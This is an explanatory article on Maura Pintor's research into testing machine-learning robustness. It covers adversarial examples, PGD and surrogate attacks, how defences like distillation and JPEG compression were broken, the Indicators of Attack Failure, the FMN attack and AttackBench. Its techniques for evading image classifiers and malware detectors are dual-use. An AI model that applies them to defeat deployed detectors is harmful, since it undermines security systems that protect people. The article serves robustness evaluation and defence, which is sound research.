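# Maura Pintor: Career and Research on Testing the Robustness of Machine Learning

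## Who is Maura Pintor, and what does she study?

Maura Pintor is an assistant professor in the Department of Electrical and Electronic Engineering at the University of Cagliari in Sardinia, Italy. She studies the security of machine learning, and most of her work is about measuring how well models withstand deliberate attacks. Engineers usually test a model by attacking it themselves and counting how often they succeed. If their attack is weak or has a bug, it will rarely succeed, and the model will look safer than it is. Pintor studies how to detect when a test has failed in this way and how to build attacks that are less prone to such failures.

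These attacks change an input so slightly that a person may not notice, yet the model gets it wrong. In 2013, Battista Biggio, later one of Pintor's doctoral supervisors, and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade trained classifiers this way. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named such inputs adversarial examples. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that Pintor co-wrote, researchers then repeatedly proposed defences and showed that they held against the known attacks, but others weakened them with attacks that were stronger or just better tuned.

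### A four-pixel example

Take a grey image of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white): x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3). A toy model computes the score

s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ − 1.9

and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Here the score is 0.4, and "cat" is right. An attacker now adds the perturbation δ = (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1). The image becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4), the score drops to −0.4, and the model answers "dog". The altered image is an adversarial example.

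The size of the change depends on the norm, the rule used to measure it. The ℓ0 norm counts the values that changed, here 4. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, which gives 0.4. The ℓ2 norm takes the straight-line length, 0.2, and the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest single change, 0.1. A tester picks one norm and sets a perturbation budget ε, the largest perturbation allowed. With ℓ∞ and ε = 0.1, the attack above is within the budget. With ε = 0.04, no attack within the budget can succeed, because the score can fall by at most 0.04 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.32 and so stays above zero.

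The attacker found δ from the model's derivatives, which are 2, −1, 3 and −2. Their signs show which way to change each pixel to lower the score. Attacks that use derivatives this way are called gradient-based. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and brings the perturbation back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. With steps of 0.04 per pixel, the score is 0.08 after the first step (still "cat") and −0.24 after the second. A third step would move every pixel 0.12 from where it started, so PGD reduces that to 0.1. The search is trivial here because the toy model has the same derivatives everywhere. In a deep network they change from point to point, and the search can stall or move in the wrong direction.

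Sometimes the attacker cannot use the target's derivatives, because the owner keeps the model secret or because the derivatives are useless. The attacker can then prepare the attack on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target. If the surrogate's four derivatives have the same signs as the target's, the attacker arrives at the same δ, and it works on the target too. If the surrogate's third sign is wrong, the target's score falls only to 0.2 and the answer stays "cat". The attack fails even though the model is vulnerable, since an adversarial example exists well within the budget.

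Testers summarize results over a test set as robust accuracy. Brau and colleagues call a model f ε-robust at an input x if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ whose norm is at most ε. They define robust accuracy as the probability that the model classifies a random input correctly and is ε-robust there. At ε = 0, this is ordinary accuracy. If a model gets 90 of 100 test images right and an attack fools it on 60 of those 90, the tester reports a robust accuracy of 30%.

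### Why testers attack a model instead of proving it safe

The difficult part is covering "every δ". One line of arithmetic was enough for the four-pixel model because the distance from an input to a linear model's decision boundary has an exact formula. Deep networks have no such formula, and there are too many possibilities to try them all. A photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour images, consists of 3,072 numbers. A common limit lets each number change by up to eight of its 256 brightness levels in either direction, which leaves about 10^3,780 candidate images to check for a single photograph.

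Verification programs avoid the enumeration by writing the network and the budget as a system of constraints and running a solver on it. This works for small networks. But Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that complete verification, in which the program must either confirm robustness or produce a counterexample, is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, the most common kind of artificial neuron. No known algorithm solves every NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Verifiers for larger networks therefore solve a looser version of the problem and sometimes return "unknown".

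Randomized smoothing is another way to obtain a guarantee. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. The guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and it applies to a new and much slower classifier. Designers can also obtain a guarantee by limiting from the outset how fast a network's output may change with its input, which is the subject of the tutorial by Brau and colleagues. Neither method certifies the ordinary trained network that a tester usually has. *AI Security and Safety*, a 2023 account of the Cagliari group's research by Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, accordingly describes simulated attacks as the normal way of testing.

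A simulated attack that finds one adversarial example within the budget refutes the claim that a model is robust at that input, but even a thousand failed attempts don't prove the claim, since the next might succeed. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and the true figure may be far lower. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), on which Pintor is the corresponding author, points out that a high figure may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the most widely used test gives no way to tell which.

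In the abstract of a 2024 seminar in Barcelona, *Benchmarking and Optimizing Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks for ML Security*, Pintor called the analysis of failed attacks "the only valid strategy to avoid repeating mistakes of the past". "Only" is a strong word, given that she co-wrote a tutorial in 2026 on networks that come with a guarantee. For models without a guarantee, though, it is hard to see what else a tester could do.

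### Education and posts

Pintor took all her degrees at Cagliari. According to her CV of 12 June 2026, she finished a bachelor's in electronic engineering in July 2016 and a master's in telecommunications engineering, with honours, in September 2018. Both theses were in computer vision. For her master's thesis, she developed a way to describe the movement of small and large crowds in video. The laboratory where she would later do her doctorate was then taking part in an EU project on the security of mass gatherings.

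She got her first job in security before she graduated, at Pluribus One, a company that members of the same laboratory had founded in 2015. From February to July 2018, she wrote software there for monitoring the security of internet traffic. She returned as a collaborator from 2019 to 2020 and from 2021 to 2023, while holding university positions.

Biggio and Fabio Roli supervised her doctorate, which she began in 2018 and received with honours on 18 February 2022. By then she had been a postdoctoral researcher at Cagliari for four months, and she became an assistant professor there in March 2023.

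Her Italian title is *ricercatrice a tempo determinato* of type A (RTDa), a university researcher on a fixed-term contract with no built-in route to a permanent professorship. A tenure-track grade, the RTT, already existed in law when she took up the post. The University of Cagliari (2025) cites a 2022 decree for it in a recruitment call. Pintor still gave her grade as RTDa in June 2026, and her biography for the October 2026 tutorial lists her as "Assistant Professor".

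Three research visits took her abroad. She spent March to June 2020 at the Bethgelab of the University of Tübingen in Germany, and May to August 2021 at the Software Competence Center Hagenberg in Austria. In 2024 she was at the Computer Vision Center of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona until October, having arrived in June by her CV and in July by her website biography, *About Maura Pintor*. For each visit there is a later paper with someone from the host institution:

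- Wieland Brendel of Tübingen is a co-author of the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (2021).
- Werner Zellinger and Bernhard Moser of Hagenberg are co-authors of a 2024 article on whether data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of training examples, helps against adversarial examples.
- Dimosthenis Karatzas of the Barcelona centre is a co-author of a 2025 preprint on forging documents so that a model answers questions about them wrongly.

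Pintor lists the visits and the papers separately, so the connection is an inference from names and dates. It is a fairly safe one.

### The thesis

In her doctoral thesis, *Towards Debugging and Improving Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Pintor splits the measuring problem into three.

A tester first needs an attack that is fast and hard to misconfigure, because a badly chosen step size, number of steps or loss function (the quantity the attack tries to raise or lower) can make a fragile model look robust. Pintor's Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and it tolerates poor settings better than rival attacks.

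Even a good attack can go wrong, and the tester has to be able to tell when it does. Pintor developed numerical indicators, published as the Indicators of Attack Failure, that a program computes from the attack's run. She also developed remedies for the faults they reveal.

The last problem arises when the model's gradients carry no usable information, so tuning a gradient-based attack can't make it work. The best practice is then to try a surrogate model, but many surrogates produce attacks that don't transfer to the target. Pintor uses a first-order approximation, which treats the model as linear around the input, to work out what makes an attack transfer and therefore how to choose a surrogate.

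This order suits a tester, who would run the attack, inspect the run, and then change the method. Pintor did the work in a different order. The transferability study came out in 2019, two years before FMN.

### The laboratory and her co-authors

Roli founded the Pattern Recognition and Applications Laboratory (PRA Lab) at Cagliari in 1996. It first specialised in multiple classifier systems, which combine the answers of several models into one. Its later work on security brought it international attention. In 2012 Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov published a gradient-based poisoning attack, in which the attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. The paper won the Test of Time Award of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022. The 2013 paper on evading classifiers followed the poisoning work.

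Demontis and colleagues write that their team was the first to demonstrate gradient-based attacks of both kinds. This is the lab's own claim, but the dates support it at least for evasion, since the conference paper by Szegedy and colleagues is from 2014. In 2024, the lab joined with the University of Genoa's Smartlab to form the sAIfer Lab, according to PRA Lab's *Pattern Recognition and Applications Lab*.

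Six people recur in Pintor's main papers or matter particularly to one of them.

Biggio is a full professor at Cagliari. According to ELICSIR's *Battista Biggio*, he was attacking spam filters, malware detectors and biometric systems before the term "adversarial example" existed, and his team was the first to formulate such attacks as optimisation problems. All of Pintor's work on robustness testing builds on that formulation. Roli directs the lab and became known for his work on multiple classifier systems. In 2018 he and Biggio wrote "Wild Patterns", a review of the field's first ten years that has received many honours.

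Ambra Demontis, an assistant professor at Cagliari, led the transferability study and has worked on making Android malware detectors harder to evade. Angelo Sotgiu, also an assistant professor there, has developed ways for a network to recognise and reject adversarial examples. Luca Demetrio studies Windows malware, which must still run and do its damage after an attacker changes it. He was at Genoa in 2022, when he, Pintor and colleagues published their checks in *Indicators of Attack Failure*.

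Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, is the outsider among the six, and that paper is the only one on Pintor's CV that he co-wrote. He is best known for breaking other people's defences. In slides for an earlier version of the work, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) include five papers that he wrote or co-wrote in a timeline of published defences and the attacks and guidelines that followed in response.

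| Work | Pintor's place among the authors | Which of the six took part |
|---|---|---|
| Transferability study (2019) | third of eight | Demontis, Biggio, Roli |
| Fast Minimum-Norm attack (2021) | first of four | Roli, Biggio |
| Indicators of Attack Failure (2022) | first of seven | all six |
| ImageNet-Patch, a dataset of printable attack patterns (2023) | first of seven | Sotgiu, Demetrio, Demontis, Biggio, Roli |
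| AttackBench, a comparison of attacks (2025) | third of eight | Demetrio, Demontis, Biggio, Roli |

### Teaching, projects and service

Pintor is a teaching assistant for two courses, machine learning and machine learning security, in the master's programme in computer engineering, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. Biggio teaches the security course, and its syllabus, University of Cagliari's *Machine Learning Security* (2024), covers threat modelling, evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Pintor is the instructor of a doctoral course on deep learning and computer vision, and has taught an undergraduate course on web programming since 2025.

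Some of her students' theses built on her research or contributed to it. Giovanni Manca wrote a master's thesis in 2021 on why gradient-based attacks fail and co-authored the first version of the Indicators. Giuseppe Floris's 2023 master's thesis, on tuning the settings of FMN, became a journal article that Pintor co-authored.

Her European projects also move from research towards use. For Pluribus One, she worked on a module that tests models for robustness in ALOHA, a project on deep learning for low-power hardware. She also coordinated the company's work on benchmark datasets and pilot tools in AssureMOSS, a project on certifying open software with many contributors. With the university, she takes part in ELSA, a European research network on secure and safe AI, and in CoEvolution, a project on trustworthy connected AI systems that she joined in November 2024. Sec4AI4Sec concerns the security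 of software that contains AI components. The news site Sardegna Ieri Oggi Domani names Biggio and Pintor as leaders of the project's Cagliari team, which is responsible for testing the models' robustness.

She co-chaired AISec, a long-running workshop on artificial intelligence and security, from 2023 to 2025. Since 2024 she has been an area chair at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, where she helps oversee the review of submissions. She is an associate editor of the journal *Pattern Recognition* and maintains SecML-Torch, an open-source library for testing the security of models.

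## Why do tests report robustness that a model does not have?

Defences against adversarial examples have a poor record. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven had done well because of obfuscated gradients. The model's derivatives were missing, random or useless, so attacks that follow derivatives failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. The three researchers worked around the bad derivatives and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, held up. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts it among the few defences that do, though with lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

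Later attackers have reused their two main workarounds many times. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) handles a component that has no usable derivative, such as a filter that cleans up an image before classification. The attacker runs the defence unchanged, but computes the derivatives as if the filter were a smooth function that does roughly the same thing. A cleaned image looks much like the original, so the attacker can often compute the derivatives as if the filter did nothing. Expectation over Transformation (EoT) handles randomness by averaging the derivatives over many random draws, which cancels most of the noise.

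A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of experience into a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. For instance, doubling the number of steps should not help an attack that has already converged, and an attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, since it could turn the image into a picture of something else. Above all, they wanted testers to use adaptive attacks, which are redesigned for each defence. They called their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warned against following it blindly.

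*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) noted that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could get wrong results, and set out to remove the manual tuning. Its version of PGD, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with steps twice the size of the budget and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps improved the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. The tester chooses only the number of steps. AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack, which uses no derivatives. On more than 50 published models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test for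 new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

In the same year, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Nearly all the defenders had known to test with an adaptive attack, but they had done it badly. One team had stopped its attack after ten steps. Larger steps alone cut the model's accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, and repeated runs plus a different attack brought it to zero.

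Pintor and colleagues say these 13 defences were published after the guidelines, and cite them as evidence that testers had mostly neglected the guidelines. At least one dates from 2018, before the guidelines, but the rest are dated 2019 or 2020. A mistake like stopping an attack after ten steps produces no error message, and the program still prints a robust accuracy that looks like any other. The Indicators of Attack Failure are meant to warn testers of such mistakes.

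### Six ways for an attack to fail

The 2022 paper starts from a general recipe for gradient-based attacks. The recipe uses a loss L, a number that falls as the model's output gets closer to the wrong answer the attacker wants.

1. Choose a starting point, such as the original image or a slightly randomised copy.
2. If the target's derivatives are unusable, put a surrogate model in its place.
3. Take a step of size α that lowers the loss: δᵢ = δᵢ₋₁ − α∇L(x + δᵢ₋₁).
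4. Pull the perturbation back within the budget.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a chosen number of times, n.
6. Return the best perturbation found anywhere along the path.

Pintor and colleagues tie each failure to a part of this recipe and give it an automatic check (I1 to I6) and a fix.

The derivatives in step 3 may be zero or impossible to compute. Defensive distillation, a defence from 2016, makes them zero by training a network to give extreme scores. Suppose a model gives three classes the scores 3, 1 and 0.5. Converted to probabilities, the first class gets 82%. Scores of 300, 100 and 50 lead to the same predicted class, but the other two probabilities are now so small that the computer rounds them to zero. The derivative of the usual loss, cross-entropy, then becomes zero too, and PGD has no direction to follow. The indicator I1 is triggered when all the derivatives are zero or when computing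 them causes an error. The fix is BPDA or, for distillation, a loss computed directly from the scores. Croce and Hein's DLR is one such loss. It divides the gap between the top two scores by the gap between the first and third and negates the result, which gives −0.8 for both sets of scores. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces zero gradients in networks trained on voting data to the same kind of rounding.

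Random gradients are harder to notice, because the attack always has a direction to follow, just not a useful one. I2 draws s = 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 from the input and compares the loss at each of them, Lᵢ, with the loss at the input itself, L₀:

V(x) = min( (1/s) Σ |(L₀ − Lᵢ)/L₀| , 1 )

If the loss is 2.0 and the loss at neighbouring inputs differs from it by 0.5 on average, V is 25%. Indicator I2 is triggered when V exceeds 10%, since such a tiny change to the input should barely move the loss of a smooth model. The fix is to use Expectation over Transformation (EoT).

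An attack can also find an adversarial example but fail to return it. Many programs skip the comparison in step 6 and return the last point on the path. If the image crossed into the wrong class at step 30 and drifted back by step 50, the program records a failure. I3 flags runs in which the last point is not adversarial but an earlier one was. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of what they call the four most-used attack libraries, in the versions then current (CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6). AutoAttack had a related flaw. When it found no adversarial example, it returned the original image, so a tester could not try the perturbed image on another model. The remedy is a few lines of code that store the best point. Pintor and colleagues wrote that once the libraries had fixed the error, researchers should re-test every defence they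 had evaluated with this code.

Stopping too soon is a matter of step size and the number of steps. I4 tracks the lowest loss reached so far, L̂, and measures how much of its total fall came in the last k = 10 steps:

D(x) = |L̂⁽ⁿ⁾ − L̂⁽ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁾| / (max L̂ − min L̂)

If the best loss began at 4.0 and fell from 1.0 to 0.6 over the last ten steps, D is 0.4/3.4, or about 12%. This is above the 1% threshold, so it triggers I4. The attack was still reducing the loss when it ended, so the tester should allow more steps or larger ones.

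Some testers attack a simplified version of the defence without treating it as a surrogate. One defence compresses every image as a JPEG before classifying it, and compression has no usable derivative. Its designers therefore attacked the network without the compression and then fed the resulting images to the full defence. The network alone was the surrogate from step 2, and a perturbation made for it may not survive compression. I5 flags attacks that fool the surrogate but not the target. To fix the test, a person has to design an adaptive attack that takes every part of the defence into account.

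Finally, the search can get stuck where the loss is flat. I6 checks for this by running the attack without step 4, so that the perturbation can grow without limit. It fires if the attack still fails, because an adversarial example must exist when the attacker can change the image into anything. Here too, the tester has to work out a better loss by hand.

Pintor and colleagues present two of the six failures as new: discarding a successful attack found during the search, and staying stuck even with an unlimited budget. Others had already encountered both. APGD kept the best point it found, and Tramèr and colleagues, while breaking one defence, counted any PGD step that succeeded. Athalye and colleagues and the 2019 guidelines had both listed the failure of an unlimited attack as a warning sign. However, the automatic checks were new, as was the finding that popular libraries implemented step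 6 incorrectly.

The tester runs the checks in an order that saves computation. I1 and I2 come first, on a handful of images, because a full attack is pointless if the derivatives are bad. The tester fixes any problems these checks reveal, runs the attack on all the images and looks at I3, I4 and I5. After each fix, the tester reruns the attack on the affected images. If these checks show no problems and the attack still fails, the tester runs I6 on a few images.

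### Re-running old tests

Pintor and colleagues tried the method on seven published defences and two controls, with 100 test images for each. They repeated each original test, ran APGD with each of its two losses, and then ran an attack with the suggested repairs. The figures below are robust accuracies in percent.

| Defence | Original test | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack | Fired in the original test |
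|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 | I1, I6 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 | I2, I3, I4, I6 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 | I2, I3, I4 |
| Ensemble diversity | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 | I4, I6 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 | I4, I5, I6 |
| JPEG compression, attacked through a stand-in | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 | I5 |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 | I4, I6 |

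No indicator fired for the controls, an ordinary undefended network (0%) and an adversarially trained one (48%).

k-Winners-Take-All shows several failures at once. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so a minute change to the image switches units on and off and makes the loss jump about. The repaired attack averaged over 2,000 random draws, took more steps and kept the best point. It still left 9%, and I4 and I6 still fired on some images. They were right to: Tramèr and colleagues, averaging over 20,000 draws, had already brought two models with this defence to 0% and 0.16%.

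Deep Neural Rejection, which adds a "reject" class for suspicious inputs, is the most interesting case because nobody had broken it before. Four of the seven researchers who broke it had helped create it: Sotgiu, its first author, and Demontis, Biggio and Roli. The original attack used the raw derivatives instead of only their signs, which led it into regions where the derivatives were no help, and it sometimes got stuck in the reject class. An attack with more steps and a loss that avoids that class reduced robust accuracy from 75% to 3%.

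The distillation result is hard to interpret because the paper gives the attack budget as 0.5 in the main text but 0.3 in the appendix. The model classifies handwritten digits, and Carlini and colleagues point out that with a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image a uniform grey. No model can then do better than guessing. If the budget was 0.5, we would learn little about the model from the repaired figure of 1%, but the original 95% would be impossible, so the old test was wrong whichever budget was used.

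### How much the indicators add

On four of the seven defences, one version of APGD came within two percentage points (two images) of the repaired attack without any diagnosis. The better version varied, as the cross-entropy version left distillation at 99% robust accuracy, while the DLR version left Turning a Weakness into a Strength at 68%. A tester who ran both and kept the lower figure would have been about right on those four defences, but would have overestimated the robustness of k-Winners-Take-All and input transformations, and badly overestimated that of JPEG compression (51% against 1%).

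The indicators look better at warning that a test is wrong. Every run in the table that exceeded the lowest known figure by more than two points, including the APGD runs, triggered at least one of them. This is encouraging but partly circular. Pintor and colleagues picked six of the seven defences because earlier work had shown their tests to be wrong, and they set the thresholds for I2 and I4 using these same nine models. Any threshold between 10% and 30% would have worked for I2, though, because V averaged 41% and 100% on the two noisy defences and at most about 3% on everything else.

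They also ran APGD on six more recent defences, five of them from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. I6 fired for all six, on two to ten of the ten images checked for each. They call all six evaluations unreliable, which goes further than their evidence, because they report no lower accuracy for any of the defences. An attack that fails even when perturbations can be any size certainly has a flaw, but the flaw may not matter for small perturbations. A better attack might lower the reported accuracies a lot or hardly at all.

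I6 can fire because an attack takes too few steps, as well as because of a bad loss. The replicated ensemble test took ten steps of 0.003, which can move a pixel by at most 0.03. The budget was 0.031, so the attack could not reach the limit and removing it made no difference. Pintor and colleagues also attribute this result to the small number of steps.

There is less evidence outside image classification. A test of a Windows malware detector triggered indicators I1, I3 and I6, but the paper only suggests repairs and gives no result for a repaired test. Tests of an Android malware detector and a speech-recognition model triggered no indicators.

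Pintor and colleagues note that an evaluation can trigger none of their indicators and still be flawed, just as software can pass its tests and still have bugs. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), an overview of robustness testing, describes a failure that none of the six indicators checks for directly. In a model with "imbalanced gradients", one term of the loss dominates another and misdirects the attack. According to Talluri, an attack designed for this problem beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

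### Later use

Some researchers have used the indicators to audit their own tests. *PASA* (2024), which proposes a detector of adversarial examples, followed Pintor and colleagues' recommendation and repeated its PGD test with 100 steps instead of 40, but the results barely changed. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) checked its PGD results with the indicators, which it describes as covering every failure known to date, but it also ran AutoAttack. AutoAttack now displays warnings about randomness and zero gradients, and Pintor and colleagues say their work inspired these warnings.

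The idea behind I6 also appears in *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress images. A 400-step PGD attack with a very large budget defeated every model but one, and the paper attributes that model's apparent robustness to unusable gradients.

Tests of new defences still repeat old mistakes. Diffusion-based purification uses an image generator to remove perturbations from an input. Talluri recounts how researchers broke it in 2025 by computing its derivatives correctly and drawing enough random samples. I1 addresses faulty derivatives and I2 addresses insufficient sampling, although I1 would miss a derivative that is wrong but not zero.

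The fixes for I5 and I6 are the hardest to automate. Tramèr and colleagues held that no tool could ever design adaptive attacks by itself. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests that claim by having language models try to break published image defences without help. Talluri reports that the best agent at the time succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of real research code, while a stronger model succeeded on 54% and 21%, respectively. Programming agents have improved a great deal since then, so these figures probably understate how much of the work a tester could now automate.

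## How can the attacks used for testing be improved and compared fairly?

The indicators help a tester notice that an attack has failed, but it is better to start with an attack that rarely fails. Pintor has worked on such attacks since her doctorate, mostly on a type with a different goal from PGD.

PGD and APGD are fixed-budget attacks. The tester chooses ε, and the attack searches for the most damaging perturbation within that budget. Each run gives the robust accuracy at one budget, so testing another budget requires another run. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify each image. Suppose it returns perturbations of size 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09 for five images that the model normally classifies correctly. Two of these fit within a budget of 0.02, so robust accuracy there is 60%. At 0.04 it is 40%, and at 0.1 it is zero.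 A single run therefore gives a robust accuracy for every ε, which can be plotted as a robustness curve, although each value is still only an upper bound.

### The Fast Minimum-Norm attack

Minimum-norm attacks existed well before 2021, but each had a drawback. The Carlini and Wagner attack trades off the size of the perturbation against how confidently the model misclassifies the image, and it has to find the right balance for each image by trial and error. The Brendel and Bethge attack (BB) and FAB, which is part of AutoAttack, follow the model's decision boundary towards the original image, which requires a heavy calculation at every step. BB also has to start from an image that the model already misclassifies. Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) is quick and simple but works only for the ℓ2 norm.

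Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended DDN's approach to the other three norms. Their attack, FMN, is a version of PGD that keeps changing its own budget. Its loss is the model's score for the right class minus its highest score for any other class:

L(x) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x), over all classes j other than y

L is positive while the model is right and negative once it is wrong. Each iteration first resizes the budget ε, in one of three ways:

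- If the attack has not yet found an adversarial example, it estimates how far away the decision boundary is and sets ε = ‖δ‖ + L/‖∇L‖.
- If it found one earlier but the model classifies the current image correctly, the budget is probably slightly too small, so it raises ε by a small fraction γ.
- If the model misclassifies the current image, it cuts ε by the fraction γ to see whether a smaller perturbation will do. It never lets ε exceed the smallest successful perturbation so far.

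The attack then rescales the gradient to length 1, so that only its direction matters, and moves the input by a step of size α to lower L. If the perturbation now exceeds ε, the attack reduces it to fit within that limit. It also brings any pixel value outside the range from 0 to 1 back into that range.

Suppose the loss is 3 at the original image and the gradient's norm is 2. The first budget is 3/2 = 1.5. If the model misclassifies the image that the attack finds within this budget, a 5% cut gives 1.425. If the next image fails to fool the model, a 5% rise gives about 1.50. The budget thus swings back and forth across the boundary, and the swings have to die down for the attack to settle. FMN therefore shrinks both γ and α along a cosine curve. For γ, with K steps in total, the rule is

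γₖ = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K))

With a start of 5% and an end of 0.01%, γ is about 2.5% halfway through and 0.7% after three quarters of the steps.

In the four-pixel model, L is the score. The gradient norm that matches ℓ∞ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, 2 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 8, so the first estimate is 0.4/8 = 0.05. Because the model is linear, this is exactly the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that reaches the boundary. In a deep network, the first estimate is rough, and later steps correct it.

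Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with the four older attacks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. They used seven models and gave each attack about 1,000 queries per run. In one comparison, they tuned each attack separately for each image, running it 10 to 16 times with different settings or starting points and keeping the best result. In the other, they chose one setting for all images.

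FMN's biggest gains were in ℓ1. On M4, a digit classifier trained for provable robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations, its median ℓ1 perturbation was 1.96 with settings tuned for each image, against 5.44 for BB. A tester who relied on BB would have thought the model nearly three times as robust. With one setting for all images, which is how testers normally work, the medians were 4.99 for FMN, 46.99 for BB and 312.3 for FAB. A poor setting affected FMN far less than the other attacks, but its median still grew to about two and a half times the tuned value.

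Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that, for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, FMN only rivals the other attacks, especially on robust models that may have obfuscated gradients. DDN found smaller ℓ2 perturbations on M4 (a median of 0.79 against FMN's 0.94). FMN was up to two or three times faster per query than BB and FAB, but slightly slower than DDN.

*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024), which Pintor co-authored, automated the choice of settings. The loss, the update rule and the schedule for shrinking the steps can each be swapped, giving 12 combinations. For each combination, a program tries 32 settings on the model under test. It picks the first eight almost at random, then uses the results so far to predict which others are worth trying. Under ℓ∞, the tuned attack gave a lower robust accuracy than the better of two APGD versions on seven of nine CIFAR-10 models and on all three models for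 ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs. A run took about 5 seconds, while APGD needed about 20 to search over several budgets. The 5 seconds excludes tuning, which took more than four minutes per combination.

Pintor and colleagues predicted that FMN would be easy to adapt, and an outside group has since adapted it. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) used FMN as one of three established ℓ1 attacks. An ℓ1 budget limits the total change but lets an attacker concentrate it in a few pixels, so they replaced FMN's projection step with one that also caps the change to any single value. On one CIFAR-10 model, a cap of 16 brightness levels out of 255 only reduced FMN's success rate from 96.0% to 92.3%.

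### AttackBench

Papers that propose a new attack usually show it beating older ones, but the models, code and computing time differ from paper to paper. *AttackBench* (2024), led by Antonio Cinà and Jérôme Rony with Pintor as third author, put 102 implementations of about 20 attacks through the same test. The paper appeared in 2025 at AAAI, a large AI conference. The implementations came from six public libraries and from the attacks' inventors, and the targets were five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models.

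AttackBench allows each attack at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. A typical attack uses two passes per step, a forward pass to compute the model's output and a backward pass to compute derivatives, so it can take 1,000 steps. AttackBench wraps the model in a program that counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns only correct classifications and zero derivatives, which stops further progress without crashing the attack. The wrapper also stores the best perturbation found at any point, so an attack that returns only its last point is still judged on its best. Fixed-budget attacks must be run repeatedly to find the smallest budget, ε, that works. The search doubles or halves ε until the smallest workable value lies between two tested values, then narrows the gap. All of these runs share the same 2,000 passes.

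To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues compare its robustness curve with that of a "best attack", which they construct by taking the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found for each image. A stronger attack pushes the curve down faster and leaves a smaller area under it. If ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ is the budget at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero, then

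optimality = (ρε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρε₀ − area for the best attack)

Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 0.9 and the maximum budget is 1. If an attack's area is 0.45 and the best attack's is 0.30, the attack's optimality is (0.9 − 0.45)/(0.9 − 0.30) = 0.45/0.60, or 75%. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores zero. The final score is the average over all models.

On CIFAR-10, FMN came second in ℓ0 with 85.3%, well behind σ-zero with 98.4%. In ℓ2 it came fifth with 90.8%, close to the leader, DDN, with 92.9%. In ℓ∞ it was outside the top five on CIFAR-10, where two versions of APGD led with about 97.5% each, but it came third on ImageNet. Nearly all the top attacks, including FMN, rescale the gradient, and none of the attacks that came first used a fixed step size, which supports two of FMN's main design choices.

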